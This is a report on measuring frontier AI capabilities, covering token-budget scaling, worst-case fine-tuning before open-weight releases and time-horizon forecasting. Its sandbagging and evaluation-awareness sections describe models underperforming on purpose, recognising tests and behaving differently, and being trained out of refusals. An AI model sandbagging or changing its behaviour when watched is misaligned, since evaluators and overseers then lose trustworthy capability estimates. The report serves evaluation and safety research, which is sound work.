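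| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
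| HealthBench (hard version) | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Larger token budgets can improve programming results, even though the study found only small gains on the two software benchmarks. Testers already use large budgets on those benchmarks, and the study less than doubled them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%.

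On HealthBench, by contrast, models gained almost nothing from more than 600 times the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running its code or trying out an attack, and help little where it can't. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, and note that a different scaffold might have produced larger gains on HealthBench.

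The FrontierMath figure is less reliable than it looks because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. The average model's gain of 11.7 points amounts to fewer than one and a half additional problems, and gains varied widely between models. The evidence from hacking is firmer, since all ten models that AISI tested on a set of 71 exercises were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

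### Feedback and repeated attempts

In half of the ten attempts at each task, the scaffold told the model whether its answer was right (or gave it a partial score, on HealthBench). In the other half, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Averaged over both conditions, resubmitting raised scores by amounts ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but its effect on eventual success was not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks.

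These scores count an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so scoring only the first or the last submission lowered the results considerably. The scores therefore show what a user could get if they can recognise a right answer. Hackers usually can, because they can see whether a break-in worked, but patients asking about symptoms usually can't.

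Testers can also spend the same total budget on one long attempt or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split it across ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded, the average on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose by only three points, and three of the newer models did worse than with a single long attempt. No way of spending the budget was best in every case, so testers who try only one will probably underestimate some models on some tasks.

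Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, although they didn't consistently use fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while most of the later ones kept improving at larger budgets. A tester who keeps the same small budget from year to year may therefore underestimate the newest models the most.

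### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared how long a task takes a human expert with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, using 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. Under a fixed token limit, a model can make a full attempt at the short tasks but runs out of tokens on the long ones. For example, AISI estimates that The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

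The token budget also affects the *time horizon*, a common measure of ability. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given success rate, which AISI sets at 80%. For the best models on AISI's hacking exercises, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. It also made the trend across models released over the past year about 60% steeper. The smaller budget had therefore understated both the best models' ability and the rate of progress.

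Running out of tokens was not the only reason models failed. If it had been, and if the tokens a task needs rise in proportion to the time it takes a human, the 20-fold increase in the token budget should have lengthened the horizon about 20-fold. The horizon grew only about sevenfold. Models presumably also fail on long tasks because they make mistakes they can't recover from.

AISI first reported the effect in March 2026, in work with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a larger token budget had rarely changed results before November 2025, because most models got stuck early. The newer models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

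By December 2026 even 50 million tokens could be too few. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a cap of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of those successes into failures. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no human defenders responded and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

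AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the price of a token then halved, the same money would add about another five points. The gains can't continue forever because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but a company about to publish weights should consider what token budget people will be able to afford while the model is in circulation.

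AISI recommends reporting scores at a range of token budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound. If it levelled off long before that, more tokens probably wouldn't raise it, although a better scaffold might. Levelling off is the more useful result for someone who needs reassurance, and evaluators can't detect it from a single score.

### Models that underperform on purpose

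All of these experiments assume that a model does as well as the conditions allow. A model could instead conceal what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI reported at the end of 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but that it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers the possibility that a model might lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces, as Business Standard reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

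Researchers can't easily practise detecting ability that a test missed when they use ordinary models, because they don't know those models' full ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced a substitute, models trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password. Anyone who knows the password can measure the model's full ability, then check how much of it a tester without the password recovers.

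In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used such models in a contest between two teams from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests while the others were harmless decoys. The other team had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first round it had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but it couldn't train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and mistook all three decoys for sandbaggers, partly because the decoys had odd habits, such as switching languages.

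In the second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed earlier but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The same training was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of a task from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training was a poor detector only because it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

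That weakness hardly matters for a decision about release, because the company needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason it did worse before. If one demonstration raises the score of a harmless model, outsiders with the weights can raise it the same way, so the higher score is the relevant one. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on examples of the test task to remove any sandbagging, without first establishing whether there is any.

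It is unclear how widely this remedy works. Taylor and colleagues used one team of testers and ten models, including those from a practice round, and their tests had clear right answers. They warn that it may be easier to restore the abilities of a password-locked model than those of a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. Training on other tasks didn't work, so testers need correct examples of the task they are worried about. In the contest these came from a stronger model, but a developer testing the most capable model has no stronger one to use. Human experts can supply examples of known kinds of attack but, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, not of attacks no human has thought of.

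Redwood Research also suggests looking for indirect signs of sandbagging, such as a score below the trend set by earlier models, but concedes that many abilities develop too unpredictably for this to be strong evidence. AISI's results support that reservation. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the task set, so a drop on a few tasks is normal.

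### Models that recognise tests

To deliberately underperform only in tests, a model would have to recognise them. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. To find cases where the model did act on it, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, it found awareness of being tested that seemed to shape one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no indication of how much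 the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar situations from real programming work. The models stated that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, which is surprising because one might expect models to behave better when they think somebody is checking.

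This seems to be because many of them misjudged what the test was for. Of the runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, 61% succeeded, compared with 23% of those in which it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material. The researchers caution that they could match test situations to real ones only approximately.

Both studies concern how models choose to behave, and a model that recognises a test can change its behaviour more easily than its abilities. An obviously artificial hacking exercise still measures skill if the model keeps trying to solve it. Testers can't establish whether it kept trying by asking it. In AISI's study of cheating, models described their own rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time, and a model that had held back might be no more forthcoming. Training the model on a correct demonstration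 at least doesn't depend on its own account.

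## Worst-case tests before open-weight releases

Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can train the model further. To get some idea of what they could do, a developer can, before release, train a private copy to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field and then test it.

Reports on earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated harm mainly by how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that refusal rates describe only the released version, which determined attackers can alter.

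A worst-case test replaces part of a forecast with a measurement. In the invented example of a model that becomes dangerous at 80 points, the company's model scored 60, and the company expected outsiders to add 12 points, with a standard error of 10. Suppose the company now trains a copy itself, the copy scores 68, and the company expects outsiders to add only 4 more points, with a standard error of 8. The expected final score is still 72, but the chance of passing 80 falls from 22% to about 17%. The drop is small because most of the uncertainty is about gains the company doesn't know how to produce, which its own test didn't measure.

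### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. Before release, Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, studied a nearly finished version of the larger model. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. Such an adversary couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train a finished one much further. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods to estimate what the adversary might achieve.

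They tested biology and hacking, two of the three fields that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In both, they first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it to answer specialist biology questions using a web browser, or to solve capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

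The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests also included several competing open-weight models, such as the updated DeepSeek R1 (R1-0528) and Kimi K2.

| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
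|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Average of four outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

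Some of the improvement came from removing refusals. On the questions about creating a threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned copy exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. The tuned copy remained worse than the experts at finding protocol errors, even after training aimed at that weakness.

The hacking results changed much less. Training raised the score on professional-level exercises by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most of the failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools, or giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from gaps in hacking knowledge.

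Wallace and colleagues tried three other ways of raising the hacking score, and none added more than four points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws, but probably not for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

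OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't significantly advance them. This finding contributed to its decision to release the model's weights.

### What the conclusion depends on

The comparison with other open-weight models overstates the risk that gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues tested a worst-case version of their own model but did not tune the rivals in the same way. When they compared the released gpt-oss, without a browser, with the other released models, at least one rival did about as well on most of the biology tests. Overstating the added risk is a cautious error, but the comparison is not evidence that the total risk is low, since tuning could also raise the rivals' scores.

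The hacking tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open-weight models. Later tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, partly fill the gap. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, gpt-oss scored 49.5, against 35.5 for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 40.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model. On CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2, DeepSeek 36.0 and Kimi 50.5. So gpt-oss may have advanced open-weight hacking ability somewhat more than one would guess from the biology results.

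CAISI tested gpt-oss alongside other models, but the scores don't measure how much users gained by altering it. NIST reports that a month after release, gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many downloads from Hugging Face as Kimi K2 Thinking had at the same age, so many people had the chance to alter it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model's contribution to risk may also depend on how easy it is to run and fine-tune, which test scores don't capture.

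The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below the High threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods under a nondisclosure agreement, describes o3 as close to it. o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, all but the one on finding protocol errors. Since the tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, it may also have been close to the threshold, in which case a modest later gain could take it across.

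Outsiders can't check how close the model came to being classified as High. METR asked for clear criteria for that classification, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. The request was one of METR's 17 recommendations, which were limited to what OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight and considers the request for criteria only partly addressed. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

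OpenAI left the third field, AI self-improvement, out of the worst-case test. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss was far from High in that field and that a little more training was unlikely to change this. OpenAI's model card reports that the unmodified model was below the company's indicative thresholds in all three fields, but nobody measured what tuning could add for self-improvement. The judgement seems reasonable for a model that couldn't get through a simulated network without hints. A mistake might also matter less here than in biology. A group trying to speed up AI research would want the best model available, so an old open-weight model adds little once better ones exist. But a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen remains dangerous even after better models appear.

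METR also notes that the study excluded actors with more resources than the assumed adversary. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result. The start-up could make the model more dangerous without intending to, and an attacker who trained it further would need much less than a seven-figure budget.

### Gains that arrive after release

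OpenAI's test could use only the elicitation methods available in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons it may not have reached the model's maximum capability, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that tests before release will miss more and more as progress depends less on the underlying model, and describes three sources of later gains.

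*Inference gain* comes from using more computing power when the model runs, as in AISI's experiments with token budgets. It can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally better Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

*Systems gain* comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Google's Big Sleep, which succeeded Naptime and was the first agent based on a language model to find a previously unknown flaw in real software. Developing a scaffold may take expertise, but others can freely copy the method once it is published.

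*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something the testers don't have, such as classified data, unpublished software flaws or specialised equipment. Few groups hold such assets, but the gain could be large. Goemans and colleagues point to earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

They suggest that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model over a given period, since the most that anyone could get out of it is increasingly hard to find. The gpt-oss study specified the resources but not the period. The period matters for published weights because an adversary with the same budget could get more out of them in 2028 than in 2025.

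Goemans and colleagues say it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on forecasts of these gains. They are most hopeful about forecasting inference gains, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computing power and performance. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, although experiments can measure the effect of particular improvements. Even the present level of asset gains is hard to establish.

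They also recommend monitoring after release, for example by watching public leaderboards and code-sharing sites and retesting the model when someone finds a better method. Once the weights are published, developers can use monitoring only to warn defenders and inform the next release. A developer that publishes without a forecast because forecasts are unreliable has in effect assumed that later gains will be too small to matter.

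Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold or amount of computing can achieve. Many of the best-known examples of systems gain, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. The gpt-oss hacking results support the objection, since none of the additional methods helped much. AISI's tests on its hardened network also support it. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, according to Help Net Security. These tests don't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol could have succeeded with a different scaffold.

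Their reply is that the number of people able to do dangerous things grows as widely available capabilities improve, even if the very best performance still requires a frontier model. This reply is strong when the decision is whether to publish a model, because the developer needs to know whether the model will ever cross a fixed level of danger, and it can do that while falling further behind the frontier every year. The objection still limits how much the model can reasonably be expected to improve later. A single clever scaffold probably won't be enough for a weak model that fails for many unrelated reasons.

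### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, tested its Inkling model in three ways before publishing it in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists internal tests, outside tests by four organisations, and a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

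This claim is narrower than OpenAI's, which also placed the tuned gpt-oss below a fixed threshold by comparing it with o3. The narrower claim is plausible because Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model even in ordinary use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on a test of command-line tasks and 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, while GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, scored 82.7% and 40.1%. The safety scores in the same table mostly measure how the released model responds to harmful requests, which is the kind of evidence Wallace and colleagues criticised. The company's tests of versions with their refusals suppressed are more relevant to open weights.

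The company says staying behind the dangerous-capability frontier is important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. The gpt-oss study acknowledged these, among other factors, but didn't measure them.

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. One stage could be hosted fine-tuning, in which outsiders train the model on the company's servers and the company can see what they achieve before releasing the weights. This would partly address the objection that hosted use reveals little about what people do with open weights. It would still miss people with the worst intentions, who have good reason to wait until they can download the model.

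### Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, less dangerous before publishing it by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. The model also provides unusual evidence of how far additional training can raise the abilities of a model whose weights are already public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training, and Forkast reports that K3's weights had been public since 27 July.

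Four days before that release, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in government tests using The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. NIST also reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

By October, Moonshot had a model built on the same base that was much better at hacking. The table shows scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* and by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

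| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Scores on a separate benchmark, ExploitBench, show a similar rise. Forkast reports 32% for K3, and IT之家 reports 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, though the test conditions may have differed.

This complicates the lesson of gpt-oss, where a limited amount of further training barely improved hacking. Moonshot trained K3 on hundreds of kinds of task with far more computing power than before, and also changed part of its architecture. An attacker with a seven-figure budget might not manage this, and Goemans and colleagues would count standard training by the developer as progress in the model itself. But another well-equipped laboratory could train K3's public weights in a similar way. K3's score in July was far below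 the most that its weights could yield.

Moonshot did not set out to teach the model to hack either. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with further training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The filtered model still scored almost 48 points higher than K3, so most of the improvement probably came from general training in coding and long tasks. METR's start-up with legitimate aims could have the same effect in hacking as in biology.

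For each task, the model received a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run code of its choice, with the usual protections switched on. Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the evidence for that effect may be weak. All five scores in the table match whole numbers of successes out of 21, which suggests that the test had 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If there were 21, the filtered model solved 17 and the unfiltered one 19, and a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. The improvement over K3, from seven tasks to 17, would be much harder to attribute to chance.

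Other evidence on filtering is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. Thinking Machines describes data selection to reduce dangerous abilities as an active research question, not an established solution.

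The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. According to Maier, the company argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open weights would help defenders check old software. On ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91%, which fits the first claim. But a closed model is a poor baseline for marginal risk, because its developer still controls access to it. K3.1 Pro scored well above GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that scored 54.4%.

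The model is too large for many casual users to run. IT之家 reports that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, far too much for a home computer. A group that can rent servers could still run it, and distillation could later transfer some of its ability to smaller models.

A filter also has to withstand changes outsiders make after release. Wallace and colleagues write that attackers might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers' own test did, for example by restoring filtered material. Someone who trained K3.1 Pro on security material again might likewise recover some or all of the lost ability. The version that scored 90.5% is therefore a better guide to the worst case than the released one. It did better than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the strongest open-weight rival in Moonshot's comparison.

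## Trend extrapolation: methods and record

Even a good worst-case test doesn't show when the developer's next model, or somebody else's, will be able to do things that this one can't. To estimate that, forecasters usually measure how quickly successive models have improved and assume that the next ones will improve at a similar rate. The trend is of little use for predicting what outsiders will later get out of one fixed set of weights, but it helps a developer estimate marginal risk.

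### How to make a trend forecast

Forecasters choose a measure that can rank models released years apart, plot each leading model's result against its release date, fit a curve, and extend it to the threshold that matters. Time horizons tend to grow exponentially, so forecasters usually fit an exponential curve and describe its growth rate by its *doubling time*. If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *D* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months and will reach a threshold *T* after *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months.

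AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Suppose a government wanted to know when models would be that reliable on eight-hour tasks. Eight hours is 30 times 16 minutes, or 4.9 doublings. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which gives a date around the end of 2028. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which gives August 2027.

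By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more in every attempt. Both forecasts were probably more than a year too late, although six tasks is a small sample and starting the trend line from a single model is crude.

### From computing power to test scores

Some forecasts use computing power instead of dates. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and its *training loss* measures how badly it does this. Loss falls so regularly as developers add computing power that they can train a few small models, fit a curve called a *scaling law*, and predict the loss of a much larger model before building it. But people deciding whether to release a model need to know what it can do, such as whether it can write a working exploit, rather than its loss.

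In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the predictable relationship between scale and performance disappears, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and the computing power used to train them. On one benchmark, when the score was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to all the available options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only 40% of questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

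In a hypothetical case, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%. The right answer's probability has doubled, much as a scaling law might predict, but the model now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of every wrong option as well.

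The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions have little in common with breaking into a network. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention a more hopeful result from 2024. Gadre and others found that individual tasks were hard to predict but averages over dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends.

The later paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds on such averages by joining many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because bad and terrible models both score 0%, and soon afterwards every good model scores close to 100%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that leading benchmarks often stay useful for less than two years. A joint scale lasts longer, but forecasting the overall index is not the same as forecasting any particular ability.

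Computing power has also become harder to use in forecasts because companies no longer publish it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) sampled 62 models and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. Only seven models had both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR. Forecasters can plot results against release dates instead, but dates stand in for the combined effect of computing power, algorithms, data and spending. The method works only while that effect continues at the same pace.

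### Time horizons

METR introduced time horizons in March 2025. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which that curve passes 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster.

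METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, which lets it put very different tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the first version of this measure combined three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a programmer a second to research problems designed to take a full day.

Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports METR's original findings, from 170 tasks and 13 models. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. METR projected that the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

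METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It did not fit an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. With data from only that early part, tiny differences could produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a sensible reason not to fit an S-curve, but it also means the data can't rule one out.

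In January 2026, METR replaced some tasks and added more long ones. METR (2026) reports that this cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed. The new estimate was just inside the old one's margin of error of 129 to 211 days. But at the new rate the horizon grows 6.9-fold in a year, compared with 4.6-fold at the old rate.

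Models soon outgrew the new tasks too. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this uncertainty made it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or due to chance.

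Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) present the latest version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

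Models did much worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons also differ by field. METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

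Critics think the charts mislead. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts implied.

Witkin's objection to the human sample matters more for the length of the horizon than for its growth rate. If everyone METR hired took twice as long as a real expert would, every horizon would be double its true length, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would be wrong if METR overestimated long tasks by more than short ones, which is possible because it has fewer human times for long tasks. Naam's evidence is a serious problem for anyone using the trend to predict when AI will replace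 researchers. It is less of a problem for predicting hacking ability, because an exploit either works or doesn't and attackers can look for targets that suit their tools.

Whether a new model looks like an advance can also depend on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models' (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). The 50% horizon is the better guide to what an attacker might do if they can retry repeatedly, and the 80% horizon is better if they have only one chance.

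### AISI's revised doubling times for hacking

AISI applies the same method to hacking exercises, with a success rate of 80% and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. When AISI published these results in May, it said it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

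The table shows how much the horizon would grow under each estimate. AISI also recalculated the February figure leaving out one model at a time, and the last two rows give the extremes.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025) | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 4.7 months (February 2026) | 5.9 times | 200 times |
| 4.1 months (lowest with one model left out) | 7.6 times | 440 times |
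| 5.0 months (highest with one model left out) | 5.3 times | 150 times |

The estimates are close enough to be useful for a decision that covers the next few months, but they differ by a factor of nine or more for model weights that people will use for three years.

AISI acknowledges weaknesses in its data. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few people have been timed on any of the six. AISI timed experts on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so AISI could no longer use them to find where either model would start to fail.

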